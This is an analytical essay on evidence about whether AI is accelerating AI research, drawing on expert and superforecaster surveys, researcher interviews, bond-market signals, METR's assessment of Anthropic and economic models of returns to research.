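The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. More spending on chips would also count towards the total, so these forecasts cover more than a software loop. But both groups thought computing power was unlikely to accelerate much. They expected the fastest gains to come from improvements made after a model's initial training.

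METR then asked both groups how likely a threefold acceleration would be if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median estimate rose from 8 to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely changed, from 20 to 20.5 per cent. The experts put the probability above 50 per cent only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters doubted the acceleration even then.

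The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. For each event, the experts' median probability was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

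This looks like the pattern among the economists, who moved closer to agreement about AI but remained far apart on its effects. It also has the same weakness, because part of the disagreement about consequences was a disagreement about AI. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. With only 18 participants, some of whose forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude, the medians could easily have come out differently. The forecasts also date from 2025, and METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before makes a threefold acceleration look more likely than it did then.

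### What AI researchers think

Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate was that AI would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. Interviews reach far fewer people but can reveal the reasons behind their answers.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers whether AI would come to do AI research and what would follow. They had invited 182 people. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

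Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But in 16 of the interviews, researchers gave technical reasons for doubting that AI's abilities would grow explosively.

Interviewees raised computing power most often as a constraint, in 11 interviews. Five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. Two thought producing ideas would be easy but recognising the good ones would be difficult.

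Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers may be more confident because they have watched earlier objections fail, but also because people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. Academics may be more doubtful because they have a culture of criticism and remember decades of broken promises about AI. One academic said that people who raise the subject at a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

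Outsiders may find it hard to tell which group is right, because many of the interviewees expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for their own use. Field and colleagues put the number at 17 of 25 in their summary, but their detailed count is lower. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such systems internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on governments.

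The study is better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view, because Field and colleagues did not choose the 25 people at random. They recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations, including contacts from a training programme in AI safety, where concern about recursive self-improvement is common. They found seven others by searching for papers on subjects such as intelligence explosions.

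Most of the doubts AI researchers raised in the interviews were about whether AI could keep improving itself, while economists' doubts were mainly about how much the economy would change even if AI became extremely capable. Someone could accept both sets of doubts or only one.

### What interest rates imply

Investors lose money when their forecasts are wrong, but survey respondents don't. Chow and colleagues therefore looked at real interest rates (interest rates adjusted for inflation) for signs that investors expect transformative AI. They considered two extreme outcomes: AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year, and AI that causes human extinction.

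Both should push long-term interest rates up. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. If fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer them more. In the simplest textbook model, the real interest rate is

*i* = *ρ* + *m* + *θg*

where *ρ* is how impatient people are, *m* is the yearly chance of death, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *θ* is how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1 per cent, *θ* is 1 and *m* is negligible, growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent would give 31 per cent.

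Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with data from inflation-protected bonds and surveys covering 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth raised long-term real rates. Share prices are harder to interpret because faster growth might raise profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction would also lower prices.

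Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues first published the argument. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly wrong.

This is good evidence that investors did not think transformative AI was close to certain, but much weaker evidence about whether they saw a smaller chance of it. Suppose investors see a 10 per cent chance that, when a bond is repaid in 30 years, they will be either dead or so rich that the money is worth almost nothing to them. They should then pay about 10 per cent less for the bond, which raises its yearly return by only about 0.35 percentage points. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or saving could easily obscure a rise that small. A 50 per cent chance would add about 2.3 points, which would be much easier to detect.

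In a later test that avoids some of this difficulty, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looks at how interest rates changed around 30 major AI model releases from four companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields on US government bonds, including inflation-protected bonds, fell around these releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that counted as good news for AI progress, according to a crowdsourced forecast.

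Investors thus seem to care about AI progress, but yields fell, whereas Chow and colleagues' argument predicts that they would rise. In a 2025 version of their paper that covered fewer releases, Andrews and Farboodi took this as a sign that investors had lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes less likely. By 2026 they had concluded that investors "may take seriously" the possibility of transformative effects.

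This could still fit the theory if AI progress makes the future more uncertain. Investors who are unsure whether AI will make them rich or cost them their jobs might want more safe government bonds, which would lower yields. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an essay on work with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, also questions the idea that falling yields must mean lower growth expectations. Yields could rise or fall on good news about AI, so they are a poor guide to how likely investors think an intelligence explosion is. They also don't show whether investors expect AI that builds better AI or AI that simply makes businesses more productive.

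### The economists' statement of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement called "We Must Act Now". It warns that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and prepare for it. According to Axios, nearly 2,000 people had signed within days, including Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, economists who rarely agree about politics.

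Cunningham and Korinek were among the statement's four organisers. Acemoglu, who made the lowest of the 14 growth forecasts, signed it, but he has not necessarily abandoned his estimate. The statement gives no probabilities and uses the words "may" and "could", so an economist who sees a 5 per cent chance of such a transformation could sign it and keep a central forecast of 2 per cent growth. In *We Must Act Now* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement of the statement, Acemoglu explained his support as a call to redirect AI to benefit workers and society.

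The statement does not mention AI building better AI either, though some of its signatories have that possibility in mind. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and two colleagues write that economists have been slow to take an intelligence explosion seriously. They cite the statement, which all four signed, as a sign that this is changing. The statement is fairly weak evidence of that, because people can worry about very powerful AI without expecting it to improve itself. Cunningham, who now works at METR, described the state of knowledge more modestly: "We are driving in the fog".

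## How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic gives the best estimate so far, which is that AI makes the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The true figure could be well above or below that. People also cite much larger figures, such as engineers writing 8 times as much code or staff feeling 12 times as productive, but these measure different things. A researcher can write far more code without doing proportionately more research. A company can also do more research without its models improving proportionately faster, because part of the improvement comes from training on more chips.

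### From lines of code to progress

Anthropic's engineers added 8 times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) roughly estimated the size of the overstatement, using a method that not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agree with. The estimate works as follows.

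1. Code output rises 8-fold.
2. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI does not help with the other half. In a standard economic model, each researcher's output then rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times.
3. Research also needs computing power for experiments. If researchers' work has a weight of 55 per cent and computing power 45 per cent, research goes 2.8^0.55 times as fast, or about 1.8 times.

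The result of the second step depends little on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and writing. Kwa found that it stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers would have stopped at twice as much code, however quickly AI could write it. They wrote 8 times as much, so the extra code was presumably of some use to them.

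The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Kwa adjusts for this, and for AI helping less with the most important code, and estimates a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times per researcher. Research would then go only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. People also ask AI for things they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another.

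But wordier code cannot explain the whole increase. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times by the second quarter. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so most of the later rise has a cause other than wordier code. AI probably also helps with work other than coding. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make each researcher about 2.5 times as productive, which by the same formula makes research about 1.7 times as fast.

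### Why people misjudge the time they save

Another approach, besides counting code, is to ask researchers how much time AI saves them, but an experiment by METR shows that their estimates can be wrong. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source software they already knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks took about 20 per cent longer with AI, yet the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

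That result is out of date as evidence about today's AI, because the models were much weaker and the experiment covered only one kind of work. When METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment, a growing number of programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The programmers who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to decline, so the new data probably understated the benefit. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) suggests that newer models speed programmers up, but the repeat experiment is very weak evidence of how much.

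Surveys may overstate how much AI helps, as programmers did in 2025. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both answers can be true, because making a chart in one hour instead of three saves two hours only if the chart was worth making. Respondents also estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, about the time when METR's experiment found that it slowed people down. The experiment covered different people and different work, but the contrast is a reason to suspect that respondents' estimates of AI's current effect are also too high.

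Anthropic's staff gave an even higher figure in March 2026, when their median estimate was that AI had increased their output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful to the company as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. Its author thought this very unlikely.

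An earlier Anthropic survey had more basic faults. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". By October, staff said in informal emoji polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

### The companies' own measurements

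By Anthropic's count, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. That is a large change in five months, but it implies a more modest gain in speed. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74 per cent, or smaller, because AI may be doing some work that nobody would have done without it.

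The growth in that share has encouraged people to extrapolate. Mowshowitz quotes a projection by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. This could happen, but the projection assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of the work was, and companies have good reason to hand over the easiest work first.

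Other internal tests measure ability. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Faster training code contributes directly to better AI because the same chips can do more training. But a company gets a 52-fold gain only if its own code is as inefficient as the test's starting code, and engineers will already have improved the code that matters most.

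Anthropic was for a long time more cautious than its staff about how much AI was speeding up progress. In April 2026 it said the effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of that speed, and that most of the benefit was in engineering rather than research judgement. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Mowshowitz, its estimate in late September was a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

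The public evidence about OpenAI, such as its automated "research intern" and GPT-6's failures at some debugging tasks, is more about what its models can do than about how fast its research is going. OpenAI's research could be speeding up as much as Anthropic's, but this evidence doesn't show it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring progress directly requires comparing a company's models over time, including unreleased ones. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic invited METR and gave it free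 use of its models, but did not pay it. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They said they would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, described the finding as Anthropic's scores rising as much in one year as in the previous two.

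Newer, unreleased models kept to the faster trend, which made a lasting change in pace more likely. The public models alone could also have fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress before and after it at the old pace. According to Mowshowitz, the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

### The index behind the estimate

That 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many tests into one score. A single test is a poor measure of progress over several years, because early models score close to zero on a hard test and later ones close to 100 per cent.

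Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a statistical method that connects the tests. It gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, so long as other models link the tests they did take.

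A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points higher should score 73 per cent, one 20 points higher 88 per cent, and one 30 points higher 95 per cent. These three steps raise the test score by 23, 15 and 7 percentage points, but each is 10 points on the index.

The index has no natural zero, so a model with twice the score is not twice as capable. We can still compare how quickly the score rises in different periods. If it used to rise by 10 points a year, a rate 1.9 times as high would be 19 points a year. METR's estimates of this ratio vary widely.

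| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using other evidence too | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The interval in the first row makes the result look more certain than it is. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, but the estimate also depends on how difficulty is distributed among the tasks. A rise from 80 to 90 per cent on a test is a small step if the remaining questions are only slightly harder, and a large one if they are far harder. METR tried different assumptions about this distribution, and most fitted the data about equally well. So the scores alone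 cannot distinguish almost no acceleration from nearly a tripling. The problem is getting worse because the best models now score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's tests.

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to public tests less than its competitors do, in which case including the competitors distorts the comparison. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, also raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models to its own internal tests. Such tuning would raise its scores, but it would make progress falsely appear to accelerate only if the tuning had increased over time.

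The index could also rise faster for reasons other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including its index. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. A new training method like this can speed up progress even if people invented it without much help from AI.

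### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the figure of 1.7 for AI's effect. If progress is really only 1.4 times as fast, the same share gives 1.3.

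The 80 per cent figure is a judgement by people who saw the evidence, and nobody outside can check it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about what caused the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas because AI could do the setup. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and used it to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. Partway through, Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR disclosed that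 one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

The finding is probably not an exaggeration meant to attract investors before Anthropic's share sale, because the company's public account of its progress was more modest than both its private account and METR's findings. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the company put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, while METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's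 early warning threshold in July.

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that the company has already reached it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

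Cotra also argues that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast.

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. Since compute is not growing any faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.
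2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough guess is 10 times.

A tenfold speed-up in this sense produces more progress than having ten times as many staff, who would duplicate some of one another's work. Cotra compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world.

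This is close to the 12 times in the emoji polls, but both numbers are so rough that the match is only weak confirmation. Kwa's formula requires researchers to be only about 3.5 times as productive for research to go twice as fast. Most of the difference arises because Kwa doubles the speed of research, whereas Cotra doubles the speed at which models improve, and part of that improvement comes from larger training runs that AI does not speed up. Cotra's result is very sensitive to the starting figure. If overall progress were 1.4 times as fast and algorithms supplied half of it, algorithms would need to improve 1.8 times as fast, and the second step would give only a little over 3 times.

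So "ten times" is not a measurement, but the argument does show that a modest acceleration in AI progress can accompany a very large change in how researchers work. Whether that acceleration can sustain itself depends on how fast the research gets harder.

### Research judgement and messy work

Most of this evidence concerns tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to grade. METR said it could be overstating the acceleration because AI might be improving much more slowly at messier work. Training a model to choose a research direction is harder than training it to solve problems a program can check, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

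TasteVal, an experiment published in October 2026, tests part of this missing skill. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same separate coding agent ran all the experiments. This tested the models' choice of experiments separately from their coding ability. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

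This is some of the strongest evidence against the view that AI only saves researchers typing. Computing power for experiments is scarce, so a researcher who can learn the same thing from fewer experiments is very valuable. The models' efficiency has also doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, AI would have matched the best expert attempts less than four months before it reached 2.3 times their efficiency. But eight tasks are a small sample, and someone had already set the research goals.

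AI does worse when it also has to make that decision. METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve exponentially at some kinds of work but were weaker at tasks that needed judgement than at coding. When asked to design new tests of AI for METR to use, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

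These results can be reconciled with TasteVal's, since an AI could be excellent at choosing the next experiment once it has a goal and still be poor at deciding which goal is worth pursuing. The NeurIPS experiment that Salvaggio describes is harder to reconcile with TasteVal. Its agents also had a research question to work from, but they used feedback badly, persisting with approaches that had obviously failed. The two experiments used different tasks and measures of success, so it is hard to know how far either result would apply to a company's own research.

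The gap between AI's performance on tidy and messy work may also be much larger than forecasters had assumed. Redwood Research estimates that when results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas, AI can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as those it can handle in METR's usual tests. The author had expected them to be about four times as long. An AI that completes a very large programming project may therefore still fail at a much shorter task that nobody knows how to grade.

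METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers there described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That is a near-term forecast by people who saw the redacted data, not evidence that AI can run a research programme.

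None of these studies followed an AI through research whose value took years to become clear. Researchers could tell quickly from translation scores that the transformer worked, but not that it would become the basis of almost every leading AI system. A year of faster-rising test scores would not show whether AI is getting better at recognising ideas like that, because the scores could rise just as fast if it were not.

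## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it

In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a simple example to show how AI research could either fizzle out or keep speeding up. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four systems need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of systems keeps doubling.

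If each doubling instead takes only 50 per cent more papers than the last, the second doubling takes three papers, which two systems can write in a month and a half. Every later doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes fewer than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more than twice as many.

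### Elasticity and the Jones model

Economists describe relationships like this with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. If 1 per cent more researchers make 0.6 per cent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.6. If that elasticity is constant, doubling the number of researchers multiplies discoveries by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

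The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). It can explain why growth stayed roughly steady during the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose enormously. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *L* is research effort, efficiency improves at the rate

*dA/dt* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

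where *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is the elasticity of new improvements to research effort. It is usually 1 or less, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent 1 − *β* is the elasticity of new improvements to past ones. Past discoveries can help, by giving researchers better tools, or hinder, by using up the easy ideas. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

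growth rate = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

If *β* is above zero and the number of researchers never changes, growth slows as efficiency rises. A company with only human researchers would have to keep hiring to maintain its pace.

### When AI supplies the effort

If AI does all the research, better algorithms also enlarge the workforce. Ord explains that the amount of AI labour is then the computing power devoted to research, *C*, multiplied by efficiency, *A*. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives

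growth rate = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

With computing power fixed, the growth rate now rises as *A* rises if *λ* is greater than *β*. In other words, progress accelerates if *λ*/*β* is above 1. This ratio is the returns to research effort, *r*, which is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Ord uses the letter *r* for 1 + *λ* − *β*, the exponent that the earlier table of growth shapes called *p*. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point.)

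Suppose *λ* is 1, so that twice the effort produces twice the improvements. If *r* is 1.2, the company needs 1.78 times as much research effort to maintain its old pace after efficiency doubles. It has twice as much, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling takes about 11 per cent less time. If *r* is 0.8, the company needs 2.38 times as much effort but has only twice as much, so the next doubling takes about 19 per cent more time.

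| *r* | Effort needed to keep the same pace after a doubling | Months taken by each of the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1 |
| 1.0 | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 6, 4.3, 3.1, 2.2 |

How quickly progress accelerates depends heavily on how far *r* is above 1. At 1.9, progress becomes ten times as fast after seven doublings, which take about 19 months. At 1.2, the same acceleration takes 20 doublings and about four years. That requires a millionfold rise in efficiency, which could easily run into some limit first. If researchers duplicate much of one another's work, the acceleration is slower still. With *r* at 1.2 and *λ* at 0.5 instead of 1, each doubling takes only about 6 per cent less time than the last.

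Progress could still be fast at first with an *r* below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which a huge new AI workforce has already cut the time it takes efficiency to double to one month. If *r* is 0.7, later doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency still rises about 30-fold in less than a year before progress becomes much slower.

### What other fields show

Researchers can estimate *r* from human researchers' progress before AI does all the research. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, *r* is 2.

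The best-known evidence from other fields is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists. They found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more research to sustain the same rate of progress. This finding shows that *β* is above zero. People often cite it against an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show whether *β* is smaller than *λ*, which is what an explosion requires.

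Computer chips show how different the two conditions are. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort that kept chips improving rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That implies an *r* of about 5. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for computer hardware historically and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, but warns that they may be somewhat too high.

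The economy as a whole gives much less reason to expect an explosion. Research effort has grown faster than output per person for many decades, which implies an *r* below 1. So *r* varies widely between fields, and evidence from agriculture or medicine cannot show what it is for AI.

### Estimates for software

Eth and Davidson therefore rely mainly on estimates that Epoch AI made for several kinds of software.

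| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but they are very uncertain. The 90 per cent range for computer vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson consider the other four fields less relevant to the most advanced AI.

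Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures upwards, because the estimates omit some improvements that companies make after a model's initial training and do not fully count new abilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones. They think correcting each omission could raise the figures by up to a factor of two, and their best guess for *r* becomes roughly 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a company with a fixed amount of hardware, because past software researchers had growing computing power for their experiments. The final range includes both a fizzle and a very rapid explosion, and it depends at least as much on these adjustments as on the original data.

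Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who published *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* with Epoch AI in November 2025. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan's worked example, in which each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, corresponds to an *r* of about 1.66, near the upper end of this range.

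### Why the data are weak

Ho and Whitfill chose their title because they do not think the existing data can settle the question. They measured research effort by counting published papers, which is a poor measure of what a language model company does. Counting one field's papers also misses ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer relies on residual connections, a technique that drew heavily on work in computer vision. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that a simple model will overstate the case for an explosion if progress in one area comes from software progress elsewhere.

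Ho and Whitfill used a second method, which gives a lower *r* of just under 1. They estimated OpenAI's research effort between 2022 and 2025 from its staff numbers and computing budget, and found that efficiency improved at about the same rate as effort grew. This method is also flawed, because OpenAI benefits from research done elsewhere. University research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise *r*.

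The measures of progress are no better. For most kinds of software, researchers have only an average growth rate over several years, so they have to assume that progress was steady. They can't tell whether *r* was falling, as we would expect if the field were approaching a limit. The vision estimate also measures how much compute it takes to train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how much it takes to run one.

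More seriously, an explosion would be far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested the Jones model. Economists designed it for research workforces that grow by a few per cent a year, but the AI workforce might grow a thousandfold. Taken literally, the model implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, but real researchers have to wait for the results of one experiment before they can design the next.

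The model also counts copies of an AI rather than how intelligent they are. Ord says it describes an efficiency explosion, or a "labour explosion", instead of an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more useful. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether accounting for intelligence would raise or lower the estimate, because more intelligent researchers might be worth far more than additional ones, but intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than efficiency.

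The historical estimates make an *r* above 1 plausible, perhaps somewhat more likely than not while computing power is also growing. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen with fixed hardware. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers to that question from two versions of their model.

### Whether today's AI has passed the threshold

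All these estimates of *r* are meant to show what would happen once AI does all the research. Today people still do much of it. A September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues gives the most direct calculation of whether progress is already self-sustaining. It multiplies three elasticities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

1. The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort. This is *r* again. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
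2. Better algorithms raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
3. More capable models raise the amount of research a company gets done. Nobody has measured this elasticity well, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort, or the next doubling will take longer. Since a doubling adds about 4.5 points, each point has to add about 15 per cent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

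To see how close the company is, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI had increased their output fourfold. A fourfold increase over 16 points averages about 9 per cent a point, well below 15 per cent. An average of 15 per cent would have required AI to make research about 12 times as productive.

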